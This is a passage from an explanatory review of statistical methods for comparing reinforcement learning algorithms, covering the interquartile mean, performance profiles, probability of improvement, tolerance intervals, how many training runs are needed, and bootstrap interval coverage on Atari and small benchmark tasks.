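Here $S$ is 1 if X's run has the higher score, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. With three runs each, there are nine pairs of runs per task. X wins all nine on task 1 and six on task 2. On task 3 it wins four and ties one, which counts as 4.5 wins, and on task 4 it wins none. The fractions won are 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, and their average is 0.54.

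| Summary | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.90 | 1.08 | X |
| Median of task means | 0.75 | 0.70 | X |
| IQM | 0.78 | 0.72 | X |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.30 | Y |
| Probability of beating the other | 0.54 | 0.46 | X |

X has nearly twice Y's mean, but only because of task 1. Its lead is small on the median and the IQM, and a run of X beats a run of Y only slightly more than half the time. Y is ahead on the optimality gap, because X's failures count in full and its high scores on task 1 do not offset them.

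### The performance profile

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores instead of reducing it to one number. For each possible score $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored higher:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The curve starts near 1 on the left and falls as the threshold rises. For the example it passes through these points:

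| Score $\tau$ | Share of X's runs above it | Share of Y's runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The curves cross at 0.8. Y is more likely to exceed any given score below that point and X is more likely to exceed any given score above it, which is why the aggregates disagree. If one curve lay above the other everywhere, every reasonable summary of the pooled scores would favor the same algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues report that this rarely happens on benchmarks with many tasks.

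The plot shows several aggregates. The height at $\tau = 1$ is the share of runs that beat an average human, and the curve crosses a height of 0.5 at the median of all runs. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean. The optimality gap is the area between the curve and a height of 1, from $\tau = 0$ to the target. The IQM is twice the area between the vertical axis and the curve at heights from 0.25 to 0.75.

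The profile is also unbiased, so profiles from small experiments are correct on average. Each run either exceeds $\tau$ or does not, and the profile estimates the probability that it does. Averaging these outcomes over runs and tasks introduces no bias.

An older kind of profile lacks this property because it averages the runs on each task and then counts the tasks whose average exceeds $\tau$. Suppose an algorithm scores 0 or 1 with equal probability on some task, and take $\tau = 0.7$. The average of one run exceeds 0.7 half the time, that of two runs a quarter of the time, and that of ten runs about 5% of the time. The expected height of the older profile therefore depends on the number of runs, whereas the expected share of individual runs above 0.7 is always 0.5.

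Counting runs instead of tasks also limits the influence of any single run. With 26 games and ten runs per game, one outlier run can shift the profile by at most 1/260 at any threshold, compared with 1/26 for a profile that counts tasks.

A few very high scores stretch the horizontal axis and squeeze the low scores, where many runs lie, into a narrow strip. Lim and colleagues raise this problem with Atari 100k. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that spaces the axis according to how many runs fall in each region, but its areas no longer correspond to the mean or the IQM.

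### Why the IQM has narrower intervals than the median

Resampling the runs within each task gives an interval for any of these aggregates, but its width depends heavily on which aggregate is used. The median of 26 game averages is the mean of the middle two, so with ten runs per game it averages only 20 scores, while the IQM averages 130. If the games' true scores lie far apart and the run-to-run standard deviation is $\sigma$ on every game, the standard error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{20}$, or $0.22\,\sigma$, for the median and $\sigma/\sqrt{130}$, or $0.09\,\sigma$, for the IQM. The median's interval is therefore about 2.5 times as wide. This calculation is simplified, but Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, which had 100 runs per game.

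The IQM is also much less biased with few runs. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.05 between three and 100 runs per game, a change equal to more than half of SPR's lead over one variant of DrQ. The expected IQM changed by only 0.006.

Trimming makes an average more precise when the data contain extreme values, as scores from a mix of easy and hard games do. When scores follow a bell curve, the plain mean is the most precise estimate of the center, and a mean that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores needs about a fifth more runs to be as precise.

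### Published results re-examined

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on three benchmarks. On the first, 55 Atari games with the standard 200 million frames per run, they compared eight algorithms. Most had five runs per game, but M-IQN had three and DreamerV2 had eleven. The M-IQN paper had reported a better median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals and profiles of C51 and a retuned version of DQN also overlapped heavily, although researchers regarded C51 as much better than DQN. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so these comparisons show only that the evidence for the claimed gains was weaker than it looked.

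The median, the IQM and the optimality gap also ranked the eight algorithms in three different orders. Agarwal and colleagues read the optimality gap's different ranking as a sign that newer algorithms had improved on average while apparently getting worse on games below human level. In the profiles, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any score threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds.

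*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also found that, outside Atari, the apparent best algorithm depended on the metric, the datasets and the amount of tuning.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, researchers usually compare algorithms on six tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Agarwal and colleagues looked at nine algorithms, eight of which had been claimed to improve on at least one of the others. They resampled the runs 200,000 times, ranked the algorithms on each task each time, and counted how often each algorithm took each rank. Based on these counts, most of the claimed improvements were not consistent, and no algorithm led on all six tasks.

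For the third benchmark, Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, they used the probability of improvement with ten runs per game. For each published claim that one algorithm beats another, they calculated how often a run of the first outscores a run of the second. The result was only 50% to 70% for several of these claims. For UCB-DrAC over PLR it was 40% to 50%, so PLR won at least as often as UCB-DrAC, which was supposed to improve on it.

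A probability of improvement of 0.6 means that a new run of the better algorithm wins 60% of the time, not that the improvement has a 60% chance of being real. The improvement can be small and still well established. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.36 run-to-run standard deviations on every task, and 0.7 to a gap of 0.74. With 16 games and ten runs per game, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03 when the algorithms are identical. A value of 0.6 is therefore about three standard errors above 0.5, which is good evidence of a modest improvement. The Procgen results show that many gains were small compared with run-to-run variation, but the existence of a gain is in doubt only where the interval reaches 0.5.

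### What the IQM discards

The main objection to the IQM is that it discards the bottom quarter of the scores, which contains the failed runs and unsolved tasks that a researcher may need to know about. In the example, X's three worst scores average 0.03 and Y's three worst average 0.37, but the IQM drops all six and puts X ahead.

Lim and colleagues add that on Atari 100k the IQM mostly removes entire games rather than unlucky runs. Nearly all of each agent's five runs on Boxing, Krull and CrazyClimber fall in the top quarter, and nearly all runs on PrivateEye and Seaquest fall in the bottom quarter. A researcher who wants a higher IQM therefore has little reason to work on PrivateEye. They also note that progress beyond human level does not improve the optimality gap.

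Their main case is DIAMOND, an agent with the best overall mean on Atari 100k, at 1.46. They split the 26 games in half according to how well four earlier agents had done. DIAMOND's mean was 21 times as high on the easier half as on the harder half, which implies means of about 2.8 and 0.13. On the harder half it was the worst of the agents compared. It also led on nearly all the aggregates that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, so those aggregates did not reveal its weakness on the harder games.

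Lim and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of the scores on the two halves, which is low if either score is low. For DIAMOND it is about 0.25. This exposes the weakness, but the split came from the scores of four particular agents, and another set of agents might divide the games differently.

Patterson and colleagues defend the removal of entire games. Some Atari games are nearly trivial and others are nearly impossible without prior knowledge, so neither kind helps much in judging which of two agents is better. They consider the IQM most useful when a benchmark includes such games. The disagreement is about whether these games are uninformative. Little is lost by dropping a game on which every algorithm scores near zero, but if one algorithm makes progress there and another does not, the IQM can miss the most interesting difference in the results.

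Failed runs do affect the IQM indirectly when it pools many tasks. If X's failed run on task 2 had scored 1.0 instead of 0.0, X's IQM would have risen from 0.78 to 0.92, a larger increase than in its mean. A failed run takes a place in the bottom quarter and pushes a better score into the middle half. The IQM therefore depends on how many low scores there are, but not on how low they are.

This also means that the IQM can average a different mix of tasks for each algorithm. X's middle six scores include two from task 2, three from task 3 and one from task 4, while Y's include three from task 2, two from task 3 and one from task 4. So a difference in IQMs, unlike a difference in means, may not compare the algorithms on the same mix of tasks.

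*Position* argues for the mean because it includes the lower tail, which matters to anyone who wants an algorithm that works reliably on every problem. Outliers affect the mean less in that paper than on Atari, because the paper normalises each score by the performance of the other algorithms, which generally keeps the aggregates between 0 and 1. The effect of outliers also depended on normalisation in the Procgen re-analysis. When Agarwal and colleagues divided each score by that of PPO, a standard algorithm, a few tasks dominated the mean. When they rescaled scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum, no score could exceed 1 and the outliers disappeared.

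When scores have a natural maximum, the mean is a reasonable choice and takes every failure into account. For human-normalised Atari scores, the optimality gap also takes failures into account, but prevents Boxing from dominating the result.

*Position* also warns that the choice to weight all tasks equally can decide which algorithm ranks first. It tests a method that works like a two-player game, in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks the task weights that make those algorithms look worst, so no algorithm can rank first merely because the weights suited it. This method increases uncertainty. With 100 runs per task, the average width of the intervals rose from about 0.15 to 0.18.

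The probability of improvement does not reflect the size of a gain. In the example, X's probability on task 1 is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if all of X's runs there had scored 3.1 instead of 4.0 to 8.0. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform gain of 1% and one of 100% can give the same probability, and they recommend reporting the measure together with others. For the bottom quarter, they suggest the mean of the worst 25% of runs, which is the 0.03 and 0.37 calculated above. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* partly follows this approach. It reports the IQM with a performance profile and also counts the games on which its method wins.

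### The IQM on a single task

Some recent papers compute the IQM over the runs on a single task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* averages the middle five of nine runs because the scores in several of its environments had heavy tails or two peaks. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the IQM for learning curves, dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs at each time step.

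On a single task there are no trivial or impossible games to remove, so the IQM drops only runs. Suppose successful runs score 1 and failed runs score 0. With unlimited runs, an algorithm that fails 20% of the time has an IQM of 1, the same as one that never fails. At a failure rate of 30%, the IQM is 0.9, although the mean is 0.7. Apart from failure rates of 0% and 100%, the two agree only at 50%.

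Failure rates like these are realistic. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and 30% of the runs failed. An IQM of those scores would drop 25 of the 30 failures, leaving only five among the 50 runs it averages. The ten MountainCar runs listed in *RLDISCOVER* have a mean of −144.9 and an IQM of −134.6, which leaves out both runs that never reached the top of the hill.

Patterson and colleagues caution against choosing the IQM on the grounds that it seems to need fewer runs. They found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties, and in Cliff World a few learned to jump off the cliff in every episode. Dropping these runs, as the IQM does, narrows the interval, but the interval then describes performance only when the algorithm works. This more precise estimate does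 not answer a research question about average performance.

The formula may also surprise readers when there are few runs. With three runs, $k = 0$, so the IQM is the plain mean. With four, it is the median. With nine, $k = 2$, so the IQM includes a failure only if at least three runs fail. If the true failure rate is one in five, that happens in only 26% of nine-run experiments.

An IQM learning curve trims runs separately at each step, so a run can count towards the average while it is doing well and drop out once it collapses. The curve can therefore rise smoothly while a fifth of the agents are losing what they had learned. *Stackelberg Coupling* avoids this in its final tables by averaging each run over the last 10% of training before trimming. A paper that reports the IQM can still show the failures by also plotting every run or stating how many failed.

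## The case that a handful of runs is not enough

A paper can't report an algorithm's rare failures if it has too few runs to observe them. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task with penalty areas to avoid. About 5% of runs scored far below the rest. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in ten runs is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

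In the ten runs, the average was too high and the spread too small, and four of the intervals computed from them, including a t-interval and a percentile bootstrap interval, excluded the true mean (estimated from 250 runs). The interval that did contain it used the sample Bernstein bound, which assumes very little about the shape of the distribution, but it was so wide that it covered most of the possible means. With that bound, detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

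Suppose, for example, that successful runs average 100 points with a standard deviation of 5, and that the 5% of runs that fail score 0. The true mean is 95. Ten successful runs typically give a 95% t-interval of about 96 to 104, which excludes the true mean. If one of the ten runs fails, the mean drops to 90, the standard deviation rises to 32, and the interval becomes 67 to 113, more than six times as wide. A researcher who gets the narrow interval cannot tell from the ten scores that some runs fail.

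Patterson and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to do more runs. On PuddleWorld, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 gave an accurate average, but these numbers are for one algorithm on one task. If an algorithm fails in 5% of runs, 30 runs would still include no failures 21% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 59 runs. Patterson and colleagues warn that even 30 runs can be too few for a heavily skewed distribution, and they consider five too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

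Other experiments had the same problem. Tomilin and colleagues found two tasks on which the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) did 40 training runs on each of five simulated robot tasks, chosen for their high variance, using an agent that learns from camera images. On the walking task, most of the variance came from a few runs that had learned nothing by the halfway point, and most of those never recovered.

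### Tolerance intervals

Even an accurate confidence interval for the mean does not show how individual runs behave. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car and got a mean return of about −425. Most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250, so the mean describes neither group well.

For readers who care about individual runs, they recommend a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of all runs with a stated confidence. An example is a range that contains at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence. The usual version makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a researcher can build it from the sorted scores:

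1. Choose the share of runs to cover, $q$, and the confidence, $1-\alpha$.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest whole number $c$, starting from 1, that satisfies the inequality below.
4. Report the range from the $c$-th lowest score to the $c$-th highest.

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-2c}\binom{n}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{n-i} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

This formula is from NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a guide to a statistics package. The left side is the confidence that the interval contains at least a share $q$ of all runs the algorithm could produce. With 100 runs, $q = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the confidence is 0.992 for $c = 2$ but 0.942 for $c = 3$, which is below the required 0.95, so the interval runs from the second-lowest score to the second-highest. Cutting off 5% of the runs at each end would give a narrower interval, but it would not account for chance in which 100 runs the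 researcher got.

With 50 runs, only $c = 1$ works, so the interval is the full range of the scores. Patterson and colleagues describe a slightly different rule, which for 50 runs leaves out one of the two extreme scores. By the exact formula, the resulting interval has a confidence of 89% instead of 95%.

An experiment needs at least 46 runs to give 95% confidence that the range from its lowest to its highest score contains at least 90% of the scores the algorithm would produce. The table gives the confidence for smaller experiments and the chance that they include no failed runs when the algorithm fails 5% of the time.

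| Runs | Chance of seeing no failures (5% failure rate) | Confidence that the range of scores contains at least 90% of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 3% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 61% |
| 30 | 21% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

Like the standard deviation, a tolerance interval converges to the algorithm's true spread as researchers add runs. Patterson and colleagues also suggest plotting the median agent, the run whose average return is in the middle. In their Mountain Car experiment, this agent's return varied considerably more over time than the smooth average curve did.

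When each run either succeeds or fails, a researcher can compute a confidence interval for the chance that a new run succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this with 50 seeds, using the Wilson interval. If all $n$ runs succeed, the 95% Wilson interval goes from $n/(n+3.84)$ to 100%. Its lower end is 92.9% for 50 successes out of 50, 72% for ten out of ten, and 57% for five out of five.

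### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood measured run-to-run variation on a much larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per algorithm on each task, and scored each run by its average return over the whole of training. The Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a bell curve, rejected that hypothesis at the 0.05 level for about 68% of the 118 resulting score distributions. If every distribution had been a bell curve, the test would have rejected only about 5%. The rejected distributions were skewed or had two peaks.

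They argue that the standard deviation is therefore a misleading summary. Their main example is the pendulum task on which 30% of PPO runs failed, because the range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not include the failures. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a share $f$ of runs scores 0 and the rest score 1. The mean is $1-f$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and the lower end of the range is above 0 whenever

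$$1-f > \sqrt{f(1-f)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The range therefore excludes every failed run if fewer than half of the runs fail. With $f = 0.3$, it goes from 0.24 to 1.16, which includes scores above the maximum.

Part of this gap arises because one standard deviation on either side of the mean covers only 68% of a normal distribution. Covering 90% takes 1.64 standard deviations, which widens the range to −0.05 to 1.45. That range includes the failures, but about a third of it lies outside the possible scores. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the same scores are 0 and 1.

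Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between those two percentiles, rescaled by the lowest score $m$ and the highest score $M$ for the task:

$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M - m} \times 100\%$$

Returns on the DeepMind Control tasks run from 0 to 1,000, so an algorithm with a 5th percentile of 200 and a 95th of 900 has a range of 70% of the scale. The plots show every run's learning curve faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. A curve that averages all runs at each time step can follow a path that no single run took.

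Tanaka and Mahmood tested these tools in three case studies, including one on normalisation, a change to the neural network that keeps its internal signals from growing too large. Bjorck and colleagues had combined one form of it with other changes and cut the average standard deviation of their camera-based agent more than threefold across 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalisation narrowed PPO's spread or raised its overall performance, but left SAC's spread mostly unchanged or made it wider. They kept each algorithm's default hyperparameters, so SAC might respond differently after retuning.

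Another case study compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and plan with it. All the scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over tasks:

| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run | 5th-percentile run | Min-max IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
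| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher median, but TD-MPC does better in its bad runs and has a much narrower spread. A paper that reported only means would put TD-MPC2 ahead, 40.0 to 39.2, and would not show that TD-MPC is more consistent.

The spread in the last column covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. On each of the other 27, even the 95th-percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000. An algorithm that fails every time has almost no spread, so a small spread is a good sign only when the scores are high. TD-MPC was below that level on 17 of the 48 tasks. Its 12% spread is also above the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood consider reasonable, the largest spread they saw in their supervised learning experiments.

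The remaining case study compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, on five Atari games. Rainbow's average 5th percentile was 48.8% and DQN's average 95th percentile was 28.4%, so Rainbow's bad runs generally beat DQN's good ones. Both had a wide spread (14.3% for Rainbow and 17.4% for DQN). When the gap is this large, even a few runs will usually show which algorithm is better, although they would poorly estimate how much either one varies.

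Tanaka and Mahmood prefer their percentile range to a tolerance interval because it is simpler to interpret. With 100 runs, the choice makes little practical difference. They acknowledge that their method is less suitable when each run takes a lot of compute, but maintain that with five runs it still represents the data better than a standard deviation. That is true of the five observed runs, but their range contains, on average, only two thirds of the runs that the algorithm could produce. The tolerance interval is more complex because it corrects for this, and with five runs, no range of the observed scores is wide enough to serve as one.

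### The price of a reliable ranking

Comparing algorithms across a suite can take far more runs than describing the performance of one. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per algorithm on each task. They ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small tasks, for a total of 1.65 million runs. Even then, their intervals separated the top two algorithms from the other nine but not from each other. In a smaller experiment with four algorithms, the interval method they recommend detected 2% of the pairwise differences with 100 runs per task, 34% with 1,000, and 83% with 10,000.

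These numbers are high partly because Jordan and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms work well without tuning. Each run therefore drew its hyperparameters at random from a fixed range, and a bad draw can ruin a run. This adds variation that a comparison of tuned algorithms would not have. Their interval method is also conservative, and in their tests it almost never missed the true values once it had enough runs.

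*Position*, whose first author is also Scott Jordan, revisited the question in 2024, comparing eight of the same algorithms on 14 small tasks. It counted how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped the leader's, and so could still be the best. Similar algorithms took many more runs to tell apart, while comparing fewer algorithms or adding tasks made it easier to identify the best one. No algorithm was best on every task, and identifying the best overall could take hundreds or thousands of runs per algorithm on each task. The paper set a minimum of 100 runs based on a separate simulation of how often intervals fail.

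Its criterion for a winner is stricter than necessary. It requires that two algorithms' intervals not overlap, which is harder to satisfy than requiring that an interval for their difference exclude zero. It also corrects each interval for 112 comparisons, one for every combination of algorithm and task, although eight algorithms make only 28 pairs. If the average scores are normally distributed and equally precise, a direct test of the 28 differences with its own Bonferroni correction would reach the same power with less than half the runs. Even half of several hundred runs is many times the three to ten that papers typically use.

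*Position* concludes that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation, and that benchmark results alone can't establish that an algorithmic idea works. It recommends making softer claims about rankings and treating a benchmark result as a demonstration of what can happen. Patterson and colleagues go further in a section titled "Ranking algorithms (maybe don't)". They argue that nobody can show that one algorithm is generally better than another without first defining the whole space of problems, and that covering this space with experiments would probably be impossible. More runs on Atari make a claim about Atari more certain but don't extend it to other problems.

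### Experiments that explain

*Position* also argues that benchmarks show which algorithm scored highest but not why, a problem that would remain even with unlimited runs. The paper contrasts benchmarking with scientific testing, the operations researcher John Hooker's term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works.

To find out how common such experiments are, it surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. It excluded mainly theoretical papers, which left 144. Of these, 131 (91%) compared the performance of at least two methods, and 51 (35%) included an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works. At least 38 did both.

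The 35% depends on the survey's definitions. The survey has a separate category for ablation studies, which remove or change parts of an algorithm to see how performance responds, and 73 papers included one. But *Position* says that testing an algorithm's sensitivity to a hyperparameter can be scientific testing. Under a broader definition, the share of papers that try to explain their results would be higher.

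The paper's example is an exploration task in a grid of four connected rooms with two goals. One goal is ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, and the other is 17 steps away and worth 10. One move in three goes in a random direction instead of the one the agent chose. An agent that always goes to the nearer goal never learns that the other is worth more.

The experiments compare two ways of encouraging exploration. One adds a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried:

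$$\tilde R = R + \frac{b}{\sqrt{k(s,a)}}$$

Here $k(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ sets the size of the bonus. With $b = 5$, a new action earns 5 points, as much as the nearer goal, and after 100 tries the bonus falls to 0.5. The other method starts each episode in a state the agent has already visited, with a probability inversely proportional to the state's visit count, so a state with 10 visits is ten times as likely to be the starting point as one with 100.

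*Position* tests a separate hypothesis in each of three experiments, with 100 runs per condition:

- **Does a larger bonus make the agent's behavior more varied?** It did, most strongly early in training. With $b = 5$ the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonuses had worn off, and with a small $b$ it tended to get stuck at the nearer goal.
- **Do restarts get the agent to distant states?** An agent with both restarts and bonuses spent more time in the far room than one with bonuses alone, whatever the bonus size or the amount of randomness in its moves.
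- **Do the methods improve behavior everywhere, or only along the agent's usual path?** Methods with restarts improved it over more of the grid, about as well as starting each episode in a random location.

For the last experiment, the paper compares $v^\pi(s)$, the return that the agent can expect from state $s$, with $v^*(s)$, the best possible return for an agent that still takes occasional random actions. The distance between them, summed over all states, is

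$$\lVert v^\pi - v^* \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_s \left(v^\pi(s) - v^*(s)\right)^2}$$

None of the methods came close to a distance of zero. *Position* suggests that a learning rate that never decreases may be partly responsible, but leaves testing this to another experiment.

A designer can learn things from these results that a ranking would not show, such as that the right bonus depends on the size of the rewards in the task. A benchmark with a single value of $b$ could have favored either method, depending on the value. The second result is less informative than it looks, because an agent that sometimes starts in the far room will spend more time there. All three experiments use a small grid with no neural network, so they don't show that the findings apply to larger problems.

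Patterson and colleagues cite the deadly triad as an explanation that did carry over. A common family of algorithms often fails when it combines three features: learning from its own estimates, learning from data generated by another way of behaving, and approximating values instead of storing them exactly. Knowing this, researchers can anticipate possible failures in algorithms and tasks that no benchmark has covered.

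Castro shows that explanatory experiments can also reveal what a benchmark score depends on. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and losing one can be set to end the training episode. This setting is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others, and changing it substantially changed DQN's scores. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) makes a similar argument for machine learning as a whole, proposing that papers be judged by their ideas and by experiments tailored to those ideas.

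### Replies from cost and from statistics

Agarwal and colleagues reply that most researchers don't have the computing budget to follow this advice on the benchmarks they use. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) estimates that the original evidence for Rainbow, with five runs on each of 57 Atari games, took 34,200 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100 runs per game would occupy one GPU for 78 years. *Atari-5* (2022) assumes slower training and estimates that one run on all 57 games costs about $35,800 at standard cloud prices, so 30 runs would cost over a million dollars.

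These costs limit the alternatives to using a few runs, though they don't make a few runs more informative. A researcher can do more runs per task on the same budget by using fewer tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood's 500 runs per algorithm across five Atari games would have been enough for about nine runs on each of 57 games. Their choice measures run-to-run variation well on five games but gives no information about the other 52. Someone who wants to know how an algorithm does across the whole suite is better off with nine runs on every game.

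*Position* and Patterson and colleagues both favor choosing a question that fits the budget. *Position* describes an experiment for a researcher who can train only one agent. The researcher pauses training, switches the exploration method, continues briefly, measures the effect, and then restores the saved agent to try another method. This gives a clean comparison with little computation, but every measurement comes from the same agent. If agents vary as much as those in Tanaka and Mahmood's study, another agent might give a different result.

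Explanatory experiments can therefore also suffer from having too few runs, and *Position* concedes that they aren't necessarily easier to analyze statistically. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives for training a policy with reinforcement learning, using a behavioral measure called the dependence gap. With three seeds each, the gaps were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. Every run's result was statistically significant against its own controls, but one of the six gaps was negative. The average difference between the objectives is about 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so the data do not show which objective leads to the larger gap. With only one run per objective, researchers could have ended up explaining a difference that did not exist.

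Bjorck and colleagues' search for the cause of failed runs shows that explanatory work is valuable and statistically demanding. Pretraining the part of the network that processes images left the variance high. Gradually replacing a trained agent's actions with random ones lowered its score smoothly, so the tasks were not unusually fragile. In the failed runs they examined, the network's outputs had grown so large that its actions were stuck near their limits and the learning signal almost vanished. Adding normalisation to address this problem reduced the variance, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

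Their evidence against another possible cause of the variation, an agent's initial weights and early experience, is weaker. They trained pairs of agents that shared both, using ten such starting points, and found almost no correlation between the two agents' scores. But with ten pairs, even a measured correlation of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63. Averaging over time steps and five tasks narrows this interval, but they could still have missed a modest effect of the starting point.

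Some explanatory claims take more runs than a ranking does. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers must test many settings to show that an algorithm always fails or is insensitive to a hyperparameter, with enough runs at each setting to estimate the algorithm's performance. Testing ten settings with 30 runs each takes 300 runs on a single task, while comparing two tuned algorithms with 30 runs each takes 60. Castro wants researchers to test hypotheses instead of claiming superiority, but he still asks for p-values and full distributions of returns. His own comparisons of Atari settings use five runs per setting.

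## Do intervals from a few runs contain the true score as often as they claim?

Castro's Atari comparisons use stratified bootstrap intervals from five runs per game. These are nominally 95% intervals, but they may contain the true score less than 95% of the time. Researchers can check this by training an algorithm many more times than is usual for a paper and treating the aggregate score of all those runs as the true value. They then draw many small sets of runs, compute an interval from each set, and count how many intervals contain the true value.

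Agarwal and colleagues and *Position* both tested how often percentile bootstrap intervals contain the true score. The tests led to conflicting minimums of ten and 100 runs per task.

### The Atari test

The Atari test used DER, one of the algorithms in the Atari 100k study. Agarwal and colleagues had already trained it 100 times on each of the 26 games, and they added 100 more runs per game to get more accurate true scores. For each number of runs, they drew 10,000 sets of that size from the 200 runs without replacement and computed a 95% interval from each set. Each run took three to five hours on a GPU, so the 2,600 extra runs took roughly 325 to 540 GPU-days. Nobody repeated this for the other algorithms, so the coverage results describe only DER.

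The test compared four ways to turn resampled aggregates into an interval. Suppose the observed aggregate is 0.50 and the middle 95% of the resampled aggregates run from 0.45 to 0.60. The percentile method uses that range as the interval. The basic method reflects the range around the observed value, which gives 0.40 to 0.55. The other two methods adjust the percentiles, one for bias and the other for bias and skew. The percentile method had the best coverage, and its intervals were narrow.

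For the median and the IQM over all 26 games, percentile intervals were reliable with ten or more runs per game. With three runs they were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that researchers may then need a higher confidence level. Elsewhere they put the minimum for aggregate scores at five to ten runs.

Intervals for the mean score on a single game did much worse. They needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games their coverage was below 95% even with 30 runs. The shapes of the score distributions probably contribute. DER's scores are skewed on KungFuMaster, have long tails on BankHeist and Frostbite, and have several peaks on Hero.

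The design makes coverage look slightly better than it is, because the small sets come from the same 200 runs that define the true value. A set of $K$ runs varies around that value only $\sqrt{1-K/200}$ times as much as $K$ new runs would. At ten runs per game, this adds less than a percentage point to the coverage of an aggregate score. At 50 runs, it would raise a coverage of 95% to between 97% and 98%. Agarwal and colleagues saw coverage above 95% with 50 or more runs and attribute it to the finite number of runs behind the true value.

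### The test on small tasks

*Position* could use a much larger collection of runs because its 14 tasks, such as Cart-Pole and small grid worlds, need little compute. It has about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms on each task, or some 37 million in all. The paper draws 1,000 simulated datasets from this collection at each of six sample sizes (10, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 runs per algorithm-task pair), then computes percentile bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples of each dataset.

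A simulated experiment succeeds only if all eight algorithms' intervals contain their true values. Eight independent intervals with exactly 95% coverage would all contain their true values only 66% of the time, so the paper widens each one. Dividing the 5% error rate by eight would be enough if the intervals were accurate, but this led to too many failures with small samples, so the paper divides by 112, the number of pairings. Each interval then has a nominal confidence level of 99.96%.

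The paper contradicts itself about how many runs the intervals need when every task and every baseline has equal weight. According to the text, they reach the 5% target only with more than 100 runs, but the graph's caption gives 50. The caption gives 100 for a different scheme, in which an adversarial game sets the task weights but not the baseline weights. When the game sets both, ten runs are enough because the intervals are so wide that they rarely miss the true score.

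The caption is more specific than the text, so 50 runs is probably the right number for equal weights, which most papers use. The general advice to use at least 100 runs would then cover the least favorable weighting scheme. The paper did not test fewer than ten runs, so it does not measure how often intervals from three or five runs miss the true score.

### Why the bootstrap interval is too narrow

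The failure with three runs follows from how the bootstrap works. Each resample draws from the $N$ scores observed on a task, and the variance of one such draw is

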